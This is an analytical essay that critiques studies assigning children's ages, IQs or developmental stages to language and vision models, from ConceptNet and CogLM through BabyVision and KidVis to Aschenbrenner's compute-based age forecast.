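Researchers gave a computer system a children's IQ test before large language models existed. ConceptNet, developed at MIT, is a database of everyday facts that volunteers contributed over the web, such as that a steering wheel is part of a car. Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, gave it the verbal part of a Wechsler test for children aged four to seven. They wrote short programs that turned each question into a few concepts and returned the statement most strongly linked to them. Asked where you can find a penguin, ConceptNet gave the zoo. Asked why we put on sunscreen in summer, it linked sunscreen to a box. (Both are practice questions, because the publisher keeps the real ones secret.)

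On a modern Wechsler test, children of each age have an average IQ of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so an examiner has to know a child's age to look up the score. ConceptNet had no age, so Ohlsson and colleagues scored it as if it were a child of several different ages. Its verbal IQ was 100 when scored as a four-year-old, 88 as a five-year-old, and 72 as a seven-year-old. They concluded that it scored like an average four-year-old.

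They also warned against concluding that ConceptNet had a four-year-old's verbal abilities. Four-year-olds average 10 on each of the five subtests, while ConceptNet's scores ranged from 7 for comprehension to 13 for vocabulary and for similarities (finding what two things have in common). The rules let an examiner choose which three subtests to combine, and depending on the choice, ConceptNet was at the 21st, 50th or 79th percentile of four-year-olds. A minor update that enlarged the database by about 5% cut its similarities score from 19 to 13, a drop of two standard deviations, whereas children do not lose that much ability by learning a few more words.

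Its wrong answers were also strange. After three clues pointing to a lion, including that the animal was a big yellowish-brown cat, its top five guesses were dog, farm, creature, home and cat. A four-year-old might well say "tiger" but would not say "farm".

### CogLM

The most elaborate attempt to give language models an age is *CogLM* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a test based on the work of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. Piaget thought that children develop through four stages. In the sensorimotor stage, up to age two, they learn that objects still exist when out of sight. In the preoperational stage, from two to seven, they learn to use symbols and begin to see things from other people's points of view. In the concrete operational stage, from seven to twelve, they learn that pouring water into a taller glass does not make more of it. After that, in the formal operational stage,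 they can reason about hypothetical cases.

Wang and colleagues took twelve abilities from this theory, dropped two that need a body, and had more than twenty people write 1,220 multiple-choice questions on the remaining ten. A question for the youngest stage asks whether a ball on a table is still there after someone covers it with a cloth. A second-stage question asks what to give a cousin who likes outdoor sports, and the right answer is a camping tent. A third-stage question asks whether cutting a stone in two changes its total mass. The fourth-stage planning questions ask for an order of activities that follows a list of rules, such as fishing before hiking and yoga before hiking.

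The question writers first had to pass an exam on Piaget. In it, they had to name the stage at which children become capable of logical thinking and understand quantity, category, space and time. The expected answer was the formal operational stage, but Piaget placed most of these abilities in the preceding stage, the concrete operational.

To connect scores with ages, the researchers drew ten questions for each ability and gave them to 207 people aged 6 to 20. They threw out 66 questionnaires finished in under ten minutes, which left 141. Scores rose with age (correlation 0.74).

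The questions have between two and five options, so some are easier to guess than others. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues scored each answer as

score = (*x* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

where *x* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *k* is the number of options. A right answer always counts as 1. A wrong answer costs a third of a point when there are four options and a whole point when there are two. Someone who guesses throughout will get about zero on average, and someone who does worse than guessing gets a negative score.

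They then averaged the scores within each stage and used 80% of the questionnaires to find the weighted sum of the four averages that best predicted a person's age. On the remaining 20%, about 28 people, the predicted and real ages had a rank correlation of 0.94. They then put the models' scores into the same formula. The table gives each stage's average score in percent and the resulting age.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Age |
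|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B (Meta, 2022) | 30 | 19 | 15 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Llama-2-chat 70B (Meta, 2023) | 74 | 72 | 59 | 25 | 14.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 95 | 88 | 64 | 28 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4 | 97 | 93 | 83 | 73 | 20.0 |
| Adults | 99 | 90 | 94 | 93 | 21.5 |

This method is better than assigning ages by impression, because people and models answered the same questions and the rule for converting scores to ages came from data. GPT-4's age of 20 happens to match Altman's "college student". But the age means much less than it seems to because of the formula used to calculate it.

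### What the formula allows

Wang and colleagues give the weights of the four stages only as a ratio, 1 to 2.6 to 1.4 to 2.5. Their published scores and ages are enough to work out the rest. With the stage averages *A*₁ to *A*₄ in percent, the formula is approximately

age = 3.8 + 0.0254 × (*A*₁ + 2.6*A*₂ + 1.4*A*₃ + 2.5*A*₄)

It reproduces every age in the paper to within about two months.

Someone who answers every question correctly gets an age of 3.8 + 0.0254 × 750, or about 22.9, which is the maximum on this test. A model far better than GPT-4 could come out at most three years older, so the scale could not show most of the progress since 2023. Thurstone's objection about adults also applies almost word for word. The adults come out at 21.5, although nobody in the sample used for the formula was over 20, and a group of fifty-year-olds with the same scores would also get 21.5.

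At the other end, a program that picks answers at random gets an age of 3.8. The youngest person in the sample was six, so any age below that is a guess about children nobody tested, and most four-year-olds can't read.

The paper also includes scores for GPT-2 but no age. The formula gives an age of about 5.4, which seems to fit Aschenbrenner's "preschooler" but is only a year and a half above the age for random guessing. To get these scores, the researchers appended each possible answer to the question and took the one the model rated most probable. When they had the model choose a letter instead, its scores fell, and the formula gives an age of 2.3.

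The formula also lets strength in one stage make up for total failure in another. A system with full marks on the first three stages and zero on the fourth gets an age of 16.5. But according to the theory behind the test, someone who can do everything up to the age of twelve and nothing beyond it is about twelve. GPT-3.5 was close to this case, scoring 6.7% on planning, barely above guessing, and it still got an age of 16.

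GPT-4 was given an age of 20 despite a similar gap. It scored 59.4% on planning, which meant putting four activities in order, while the adults scored 95.6%. On judging how two statements relate, it scored 61% and the adults 82%. Planning is one of three abilities in the fourth stage, so raising GPT-4 to the adult level on it would add less than a year. If GPT-4 had done no better than chance at planning, its age would have dropped only to 18.7, which is still an adult age.

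In the method's defence, any summary number loses detail, and Wang and colleagues print all ten scores and point out that GPT-4 plans far worse than people. An average also works reasonably well for the people in their sample, since a sixteen-year-old who is good at the third stage usually has some of the abilities of the fourth. But we can't assume the same of a model without checking.

The formula also uses the second of Thurstone's two meanings of mental age. It estimates the average age of people with a given set of scores, in a sample aged 6 to 20. A sample aged 6 to 60 would have produced a different formula and a different age for GPT-4.

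Some of the paper's other conclusions are shakier. Wang and colleagues say that Llama-2-chat 70B did far better at every stage than the version without chat training, but their full table gives the two models identical scores, presumably through a copying mistake. They also used prompts to "erase" single abilities from GPT-3.5 and found that its scores on school word problems dropped, even when the erased ability was empathy. They concluded that a model's performance on practical tasks rises and falls with its cognitive abilities. However, the prompt for erasing empathy began by asking the model to imagine itself as a child aged two to seven. A model that followed this instruction would do worse at maths whether or not maths has anything to do with empathy.

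### Six years old, or seven, or three

Around the same time, Michal Kosinski of Stanford was comparing models with much younger children. He tested for theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe and want. The standard test for children is a false-belief task. In one kind, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the question is what she thinks is in the bag. In another, somebody moves a marble while Sally is out of the room, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Most three-year-olds answer according to what they themselves know, and most five-year-olds answer correctly.

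In March 2023, Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, reported that the first version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of 40 such tasks, like a child of three and a half. A later version solved 70%, like a six-year-old. GPT-3.5 got nine out of ten, which put it on a par with a seven-year-old, according to Discover Magazine's *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?*

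Critics doubted that the models were tracking anyone's beliefs. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, changed the stories slightly so that they no longer involved a false belief. If the popcorn bag is transparent, for example, Sam can see what is in it, and the label no longer matters. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 passed many of the original tasks but failed the altered ones, still answering as if Sam believed the label. A seven-year-old who made that mistake would probably not have been listening, but GPT-3.5 seems to have been completing a familiar kind of story.

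Kosinski made his test much stricter in the newer version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. Each of the 40 tasks has a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model must answer 16 prompts correctly to solve a task. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, which Kosinski said matched the performance of six-year-olds.

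GPT-3.5 had not necessarily got worse at anything. If it answered each prompt correctly nine times out of ten, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all 16 right in

0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19

or 19% of tasks. Mistakes tend to cluster, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that nine out of ten on one scoring rule and one in five on another can describe the same behaviour. The children's results came from earlier studies, which typically asked a question or two per story. Kosinski compared GPT-4's score on a strict rule with children's scores on a lenient one, which probably made GPT-4 look younger than it should have.

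Second-hand accounts add to the confusion. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* gives 35% for GPT-3.5 and 90% for GPT-4, apparently from an intermediate version of the study. *Making sense of transformer success* reports GPT-3.5 as a three-year-old and GPT-4 as a seven-year-old. The literature therefore gives GPT-3.5's age as three, seven or, in CogLM, 16.

GPT-4 was rated as a six-year-old here and a 20-year-old on CogLM because the two tests have different maximum ages. Nearly all children pass false-belief tasks by the age of six or seven, so the test cannot give an age much higher than that, while CogLM can go up to 22.9. GPT-4 scored fairly close to the top of each scale, so the ages reflect the limits of the tests more than they reflect the model's ability.

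GPT-4 scores at a higher age on harder tests of theory of mind. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023) compared 11 models with children aged seven to ten on tasks such as working out what one person thinks another believes, and found that the GPT models trained to follow instructions often did better than the children. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared language models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat the people at false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but did badly at recognising a faux pas, where somebody says something awkward without realising it.

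That result turned out to be misleading. When the researchers varied the questions, they found that GPT-4 could work out that the speaker probably didn't know, but would not commit to saying so. Llama 2 had beaten people on the same test, but its success was an illusion, because it tended to say that the speaker didn't know regardless of the story. Converting the faux pas scores into ages would therefore have made Llama 2 older than GPT-4.

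It is still too strong to say that GPT-4 only followed surface cues. Kosinski's newer tasks include controls much like Ullman's alterations. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the tasks from scratch, so GPT-4 could not have memorised them, and it still solved three-quarters of them. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a reply to Kosinski, ask researchers to rule out simpler explanations such as learned associations, as people who study animal minds have had to do. That seems right, but until researchers do so, they can't use these tests to give the model an age.

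### An average sixteen-year-old, on paper

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, wanted to know whether an AI tutor for children can behave as if it were a certain age, because a tutor that reasons and remembers like an adult may explain things badly to a seven-year-old. They built ten web-based tests modelled on the Wechsler scale for schoolchildren. An agent takes them in a browser, clicking and typing to repeat lists of digits, define words, arrange blocks and match symbols against the clock.

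They told each agent to act as a child of 7, 10, 13 or 16, and converted its scores using the norms for that age. The table gives GPT-5.4's results on a scale where 100 is average for the age and 15 points is one standard deviation.

| Told to be | Overall | Verbal | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning | Processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 131 | 180 | 180 | 70 | 79 |
| 10 | 120 | 174 | 180 | 56 | 65 |
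| 13 | 102 | 144 | 171 | 52 | 52 |
| 16 | 103 | 137 | 167 | 52 | 68 |

GPT-5.4's overall score is that of an average sixteen-year-old, but no sixteen-year-old has a working memory score of 167 and a perceptual reasoning score of 52. A common rule of thumb among psychologists who use the Wechsler scale is to disregard a child's overall score if the best and worst areas are 23 or more points apart. GPT-5.4's are 115 points apart. Its memory score is high because the digits stay in its input and it can copy them out. Its perceptual score is low because those tests depend on seeing, which such models do much less well.

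GPT-5.4 earned 53% of the available points when told to be seven years old and 52% when told to be sixteen. Its IQ score fell as the assigned age rose because the norms are higher for older children and its performance barely changed, as had happened with ConceptNet.

Shen and colleagues then tried harder to hold the agents back. They collected recordings and writing by children aged 6 to 17, measured features such as sentence length and vocabulary, and had GPT-5.4 turn these into detailed rules for each age, including limits on how much an agent could carry over from page to page. With these rules, GPT-5.4's share of the points rose with its assigned age, from 41% to 50%. The commercial models from Google and Alibaba followed a similar pattern, but the two smaller open models did not. GPT-5.4 still had a verbal score of 158 when acting as a child of six to eight. The limits on carryover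 lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's working memory score, but GPT-5.4's stayed at 180.

The norms are the weakest part of the study. The real Wechsler questions are confidential, so Shen and colleagues wrote their own, but they converted the scores with the official tables, which come from children who took the real test. The paper reports no results from children on the new questions, so if these are easier or harder than the originals, every IQ in the table is off by an unknown amount. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the processing-speed scores include the time a model's servers take to respond. Each agent took each test once, with settings that make its answers as repeatable as possible, so the scores have no error bars.

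None of this weakens the study's main finding much, because that finding is about whether scores change with the age given in the instruction. But it means the study isn't good evidence that GPT-5.4 is sixteen.

### Stages for adults

Piaget's stages end in adolescence, and by 2026 most models could pass the tests based on them. The psychologist Robert Kegan proposed stages that continue through adult life and describe how people make sense of their experience. Greater intelligence alone doesn't move anyone to a higher stage. At stage 2, people organise their lives around their own needs and treat rules as obstacles or tools. At stage 3, they take their values from the people and groups they belong to. At stage 4, they judge other people's expectations by their own values. At stage 5, they can step back from their own values too, and live with contradictions between belief systems. Most adults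 are around stages 3 and 4, and few reach stage 5.

Trained assessors usually determine a person's developmental stage through an interview of an hour or more. Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco (2026), in *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs*, replaced the interview with 20 unfinished sentences, such as "When a promise is broken..." and "If I am asked to compromise...". They had 29 models complete all 20, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each set of answers three times.

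GPT-3.5 Turbo was at stage 2, and Llama 2 and Llama 3 were at stage 3. Most newer large models were at stage 4, GPT-5.5 was between 4 and 5, and only Claude Opus 4.6 was at stage 5. Ratings rose steadily with release date. Xiao and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming that models have human developmental stages, and that the ratings describe the text.

Their caution is well founded. Gemini attributed GPT-3.5's low rating to its mostly single-word answers, such as "Disappointed", "Relieved" and "Negotiate". But the instructions allowed a single word and told respondents to write the first thing that came to mind. GPT-3.5 followed those instructions, while the newer models wrote more. Later training has also rewarded a balanced, reflective tone, which closely resembles how the higher stages sound in writing.

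No person checked the ratings of the models' answers. In another part of the study, 83 people completed the same sentences, and three human raters agreed only moderately with one another. A model's rating matched the human verdict exactly in 46% of cases and was within half a stage in 83%. That accuracy might be enough to distinguish GPT-3.5 from Claude, but not GPT-5.4 (stage 4) from GPT-5.5. When participants asked their own chatbots to rate them from past conversations, the average rating was about half a stage higher than the human raters' average, and there was almost no agreement on individuals.

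Another part of the study gives the strongest reason to doubt that a model has a stage. Xiao and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of 23 people from the literature on adult development, at stages from 2 to 5, and asked it to complete the sentences as each of them would. Two human raters who did not know the intended stages scored the results, and their scores were never more than half a stage off. Without a description, Gemini scored at stage 4. With one, it could write like someone at stage 2, who cares only about what he can get out of a deal, or like someone at stage 5, which Kegan thought most people never reach.

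## Frontier models against young children on visual tasks

GPT-5.4 scored lowest on the visual parts of the children's IQ tests. Most leading models now accept images as well as text, and in January 2026 two research groups gave such models picture puzzles that young children can do. Models that pass university exams did worse on these puzzles than six-year-olds.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving are very complicated but feel effortless to us because animals have been doing them for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning feels hard only because it is recent. Language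 models have a further handicap because they learn mostly from text, and people seldom write down how they follow a line with their eyes.

### BabyVision

In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) built the BabyVision benchmark around 22 types of puzzle, chosen from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. They picked four or five example images of each type and searched the web for similar ones, which gave them about 4,000 candidates. They removed images that contained a lot of text or required cultural knowledge. Annotators then wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution for each suitable image, and a question was kept only if two independent experts agreed on the answer and the reasoning. This left 388 questions.

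The questions fall into four groups: telling similar shapes apart, following lines and paths, picturing objects in three dimensions, and spotting patterns. About a third are multiple choice, and the rest need a short answer such as a number. Chen and colleagues ran each model three times at its highest reasoning setting and averaged the scores. Another language model checked each answer against the key, and its results always agreed with those of human markers.

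Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered every question and got 94.1% right. Of the twelve models in the main comparison, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest, at 49.7%. The best open model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, got 22.2%. The table shows percentage scores on some of the puzzle types.

| Puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
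|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a line through crossings | 100 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 0 |
| Work out which ends of tangled lines connect | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 | 8.8 |
| Find the odd one out | 87.5 | 56.3 | 9.4 | 0 |
| Find the matching figures | 80 | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Count the blocks in a 3D stack | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 | 9.1 |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100 | 67.9 | 67.9 | 19.1 |
| All 388 questions | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 | 14.2 |

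Each type has only about 18 questions on average, so a single question changes a model's score by more than five percentage points, and small differences between models mean little. The large differences are hard to attribute to chance. Gemini did well on the first kind of line puzzle and very badly on the second. GPT-5.2 did worse than Gemini on the first and better on the second.

In one puzzle, lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini described the cup's line in words, as going left, curving down and running along the bottom. It switched to a different line partway along, and so put the cup and the apple core in each other's bins. Chen and colleagues think this error is typical. They think the models turn a picture into words before reasoning about it, and lose whatever words can't capture, such as the exact curve of an edge. This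 explanation is consistent with the models' better scores on logical patterns, where the rule is easy to state.

### Twenty questions for eighty children

Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the test's questions to 80 children from a single school, 20 each at ages three, six, ten and twelve, who had one 45-minute class period to finish. Gemini scored higher than the three-year-olds but about 20 points lower than the six-year-olds. Most of the other models scored well below the three-year-olds.

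The 20-point gap is four questions on a 20-question test. Averaging over 20 children makes the six-year-olds' score fairly steady, but the gap depends heavily on which questions were chosen. The test left out at least two of the 22 puzzle types, and a different set of 20 questions could easily have given a gap of two questions or six.

The paper's abstract also goes too far when it says that even three-year-olds solve these tasks effortlessly. Gemini scored 20 points below the six-year-olds, so it must have missed at least about a fifth of the 20 questions, and the three-year-olds did worse than Gemini. Some of their mistakes may have had nothing to do with seeing, because three-year-olds can't read the questions and rarely sit still for 45 minutes.

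The pilot puts Gemini at the level of a child between three and six, with a wide margin of error. The same model scores 92.8% on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images in 30 subjects. One reason for the contrast is that models can answer some MMMU questions without seeing the images. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which models got 42.9% without them. If a question shows a medical scan and describes the patient's symptoms, a model that knows enough medicine can often guess the answer from the symptoms.

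### Three children and a five-legged cat

In *KidVis*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026, not the CogLM team) tested whether 20 models could see as well as a six-year-old. They wrote ten tasks of 50 multiple-choice questions each, including reading a clock, finding a shape hidden among crossing lines, fitting jigsaw pieces and following a path through a spiral maze. The children averaged 95.3 out of 100, while GPT-5 scored 67.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.5. Most open models scored below 40, and the weakest scored around 24, about what guessing among four options would give.

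The three children tested were six or seven years old, and three is too few to show what is normal for that age, however many questions they answer. Wang and colleagues describe the tasks as instinctive, which is true of finding a hidden shape, but at least one task, telling the time, is something children are taught. The Common Core expects American pupils to read a clock to the hour and half-hour in first grade, and to the nearest five minutes only in second grade, so a six-year-old who reads clocks almost perfectly is ahead of the standard.

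The models' reported mistakes are more informative than the gap between models and children. When a picture showed a cat with five legs, models often answered that it had four, because what they had learned from training about cats overrode the picture. A six-year-old asked to count the legs would count them.

Like BabyVision, KidVis found line-following especially hard for models. GPT-5 scored 48 on tasks involving visual tracking and 82 on those involving visual memory. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is how models take in images. A model typically cuts a picture into small squares and turns them into visual tokens, so it has to piece a long thin line back together from dozens of parts. GPT-3 had a similar problem with words spelled backwards.

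KidVis also reports that larger models did no better. In the Qwen3-VL family, the version with 4 billion weights scored 34, the 8-billion version 39 and the 30-billion version 36. The paper calls this a paradox, since models usually improve as they grow. But size did help on BabyVision, where the largest Qwen3-VL model got 22.2% and the one with 8 billion weights got 13.1%. On KidVis, GPT-4o scored 40 and GPT-5, released about fifteen months later, scored 67, which closed nearly half the gap to the children.

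### Abilities that babies have

Developmental psychologists use "core knowledge" to mean the basic understanding of objects, space and other people that seems to be present very early in life. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested 230 models for this understanding in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, using 1,503 questions about images and videos. The questions covered twelve abilities, arranged by Piaget's stages. The human average was 87.0%, and the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 74.9%.

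The twelve-point gap matters less than where it came from. The table compares people with two models on four of the abilities.

| Ability | Piaget's stage | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | sensorimotor | 88.1 | 52.9 | 57.0 |
| Seeing a scene from someone else's position | concrete operational | 92.0 | 43.1 | 55.2 |
| Understanding what someone intends | formal operational | 82.0 | 85.2 | 87.5 |
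| Choosing and using tools | formal operational | 91.9 | 96.9 | 98.2 |

The models did better than people on the abilities that Li and colleagues say develop last in childhood, and much worse on some of those that develop first. This is close to Moravec's paradox. It also complicates the age comparison, because GPT-4o would count as an adult based on the last two rows and a baby based on the first.

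The first row needs some care, though. No children took the test, and the people in this study were adults, apparently the 20 online workers who helped to check the questions. A typical question about hidden objects shows a video in which somebody shuffles several cups, one of which has a ball under it. A baby who looks for a toy under a cloth knows that hidden objects exist, but she couldn't follow the shuffled cups, and some adults can't either. The questions are named after an ability that babies have, but answering them takes more than that ability.

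To check whether the models were relying on familiar patterns, Li and colleagues also altered the images in 45 questions so that the opposite answer became correct. In one original, a bridge seems to get narrower as it recedes, and the right answer is that this is only perspective. Some of the strongest models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered versions, which suggests that they were recognising a well-known kind of picture. GPT-3.5 had failed in the same way on Ullman's question about a transparent popcorn bag.

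### Can the models see more than they can say?

People usually trace a maze with a finger and point at the odd one out. A model that has to answer in words might therefore perceive more than its answers show. To test this, Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of the questions for image-generating models, which had to draw the answer on the picture.

The results give this idea little support. The best image generator, Google's Nano Banana Pro, scored 18.3% overall, and none of the three tested solved a single maze or tangled-line puzzle. In the introduction, Chen and colleagues mention promising gains on visual tracking, but that group of tasks had the lowest score in their results, at 6.7%. One image generator beat all the text-answering models at counting 3D blocks, with 26.7% against 20.5%, but the drawing test had only five block-counting questions, so the difference is about a third of a question.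 Chen and colleagues also warn that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

*ResVision* (2026), by the AllSpark Team, provides better evidence that models take in more than they can use. The researchers showed a small version of Qwen 3.8 strips with 6 to 20 objects spread across ten visual tokens. They also trained a very simple program to read the count from the model's internal encoding of the picture, and it was right on every strip held back for testing. The model's own answers were at least 93% correct when there were fewer objects than tokens, 27% correct when there was one object per token, and never correct when there were more objects than tokens.

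So the information reached the model, but the model failed to use it. The problem seems to have been combining information spread over neighbouring tokens. Difficulty putting the answer into words is an unlikely explanation, because numbers are easy to put into words. A person with good eyesight who kept losing count would also do badly on the test, and we wouldn't say that the test had underestimated her.

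### Practising on similar puzzles

Training might close the gap, and Chen and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They collected 1,400 more puzzles and used them to train the Qwen3-VL model with 8 billion weights by reinforcement learning. Its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. It improved most at completing patterns, from 23% to 45%, but its score on tangled lines fell from 12% to 4%. The researchers think the training mainly taught the model to reason at greater length in words, which doesn't help much with following a line.

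This experiment trained one small model for a few days, on puzzles easier than the test (the untrained model already solved 34% of them). A large company can do far more, and has an incentive to, because developers now list BabyVision among their benchmarks when they launch a model. Sutskever suspects that companies choose training tasks with such benchmarks in mind. Some later models may also have seen the questions and answers, which have been public since the paper came out.

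### Scores since January 2026

In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published BabyVision scores for its new Kimi K3 model and four competitors (Kimi, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9%, Kimi K3 85.7%, GPT-5.5 83.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.2%. Six months earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 14.2%. On these figures, the gap between the best model and the adults shrank from 44 points to less than 4.

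However, these models could write and run Python programs, which can enlarge part of a picture, compare two shapes pixel by pixel or follow a line by its colour. Kimi reports BabyVision scores only with Python, but gives scores both with and without it for several other visual benchmarks. On one of these, a set of deliberately difficult visual puzzles called ZeroBench, Claude Fable 5 scored 23% without Python and 46% with it. On Kimi's own test of basic visual perception, the models worked without Python and none scored above 60%. Kimi gives no human score for that test, so we can't tell how far behind people the models are.

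*ResVision* gives a rough idea of what newer models can do on BabyVision with less assistance. In November 2026 it tested Kimi K3 and the smaller "Flash" versions of Qwen 3.8, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1. Without added software, the models' average scores on the four groups of puzzles ranged from 40% to 64%, at least 28 points below adults in each group. With software that resizes each picture to suit its level of detail and lets the model zoom in while keeping the whole picture in view, the averages rose to between 51% and 90%. Models still did worst at following lines and paths, averaging 50.7% compared with 94.6% for adults. None of the four was among the strongest models of the time, and Claude Fable 5 would probably have done better.

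Nobody in these studies gave six-year-olds the full test, but the pilot allows a guess. If the pilot's 20 questions were about as hard as the rest of the test, six-year-olds would score somewhere near 70%. Every model in Kimi's table scores well above that. The four models that the ResVision group tested averaged below it in every group of puzzles until they had help.

It is not obvious which result is fair. A child can put her finger on the line, and letting a model zoom in seems no different from letting her hold the page closer. Letting the model use a program that traces the line is more like letting her have someone else do the puzzle, although the model has to write the program. Allowing such programs could be enough to move Kimi K3 from below the level of a six-year-old to above it.

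## The forecast of a second preschooler-to-high-schooler jump

Aschenbrenner gave the models school ages so that he could say how far the next ones would get. His argument in the essay's first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, comes down to four claims:

1. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 OOMs, and developers also unhobbled the models, which turned text predictors into chatbots.
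2. Over those four years, the models went from preschooler to smart high schooler.
3. By the end of 2027, effective compute will grow by another 3 to 6 OOMs, with a best guess of about 5, and unhobbling will turn the chatbots into agents that work on their own.
4. A similar amount of growth brings a similar jump in ability.

He concludes that models will probably outperform PhDs by then, and calls it "strikingly plausible" that they will do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

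Aschenbrenner argues for the third claim in detail. Raw compute had been growing by about half an OOM a year, and better algorithms had been adding about another half. That gives 4 OOMs in four years, or almost 5 between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2027. The bottom of his range, 3 OOMs, is only half to two-thirds of the distance between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He leaves unhobbling out of the count because he finds it hard to put on the same scale, but he cites an Epoch AI survey that found such techniques typically improve benchmark results by the same amount as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute.

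The fourth claim gets much less support. Aschenbrenner writes that models "predictably, reliably get better" with each OOM, and there is good evidence for that. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on a set of coding problems from models that had used at most a thousandth of its compute. But the coding results form a smooth line only on a particular logarithmic scale, and he says in a footnote that showing such trends is "usually just a matter of finding the right log-log graph". Any steadily rising curve becomes straight on the right scale, and on that scale every OOM brings the same gain by construction. The straight line is therefore a good reason to expect GPT-4's successors to be better, but no reason to expect an improvement as large as the one from preschool to high school, which he can only get from the age comparisons.

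### Years of age per OOM

Aschenbrenner never does the sum, but it is short. If a preschooler is 4 and a high schooler is 17, the models aged 13 years in four, which is where his remark about "roughly 3x the pace of child development" comes from. Divided by the growth in effective compute, this gives

13 / 6 ≈ 2.2 to 13 / 4.5 ≈ 2.9 years of age per OOM

Five more OOMs would add 11 to 14 years, so the models of late 2027 would be 28 to 31 years old. His full range of 3 to 6 OOMs would make them about 23 to 34.

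The sum gives an age, and Aschenbrenner turns it into a qualification by assuming that the smart high schooler stays in education. The age fits his forecast because Americans typically earn a doctorate at about 31, but most people of 31 don't have one.

The rate also depends on who chose the ages. By his figures, GPT-4 used 1.5 to 2 OOMs more raw compute than GPT-3. He also thinks nearly all of the 1 to 2 OOMs of algorithmic gains came after GPT-3, because GPT-3 was basically a larger GPT-2. Together, these add up to 2.5 to 4 OOMs between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The table applies this range to the three speakers' labels, with the same assumed ages as before.

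| | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Years of age per OOM | Age after 5 more OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murati | 2 to 17 | 3.8 to 6 | 36 to 47 |
| Aschenbrenner | 8 to 17 | 2.3 to 3.6 | 28 to 35 |
| Altman | 17 to 20 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 24 to 26 |

The models and compute are the same in every row, but Altman's labels imply that another 5 orders of magnitude would produce a model comparable to a student in the first years of graduate school, while Murati's imply one comparable to a professor.

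### A year of school is not a fixed amount

Even if everyone agreed on the ages, equal gaps in age would not be equal gaps in ability. In 2008, Carolyn Hill, Howard Bloom, Alison Rebeck Black and Mark Lipsey published American pupils' average yearly gains, calculated from the national norms of seven reading tests and six mathematics tests. They divided each gain by the standard deviation of pupils' scores, so a gain of 1.0 would lift an average pupil to about the 84th percentile of her starting grade. The table shows some of their figures.

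| From spring of | To spring of | Reading | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 1st grade | 1.52 | 1.14 |
| 1st grade | 2nd grade | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 2nd grade | 3rd grade | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 5th grade | 6th grade | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 8th grade | 9th grade | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 11th grade | 12th grade | 0.06 | 0.01 |

In both subjects, pupils gain more in the first three years after kindergarten than in the next nine. Part of this slowdown may come from the measure, because the same gain looks smaller if older pupils' scores are more spread out. Twelfth-graders also have little reason to try hard on a test that doesn't count. But people who have taught both six-year-olds and seventeen-year-olds would expect the general pattern.

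Gains on general ability tests mostly stop after school. In 2015, Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine compared the scores of tens of thousands of people of different ages. Speed at matching symbols peaked at about 18 or 19, short-term memory peaked between the mid-twenties and mid-thirties, and vocabulary kept growing into the sixties. A 30-year-old knows more words than she did at 17 and may know a great deal about her field, but she is not much better at puzzles.

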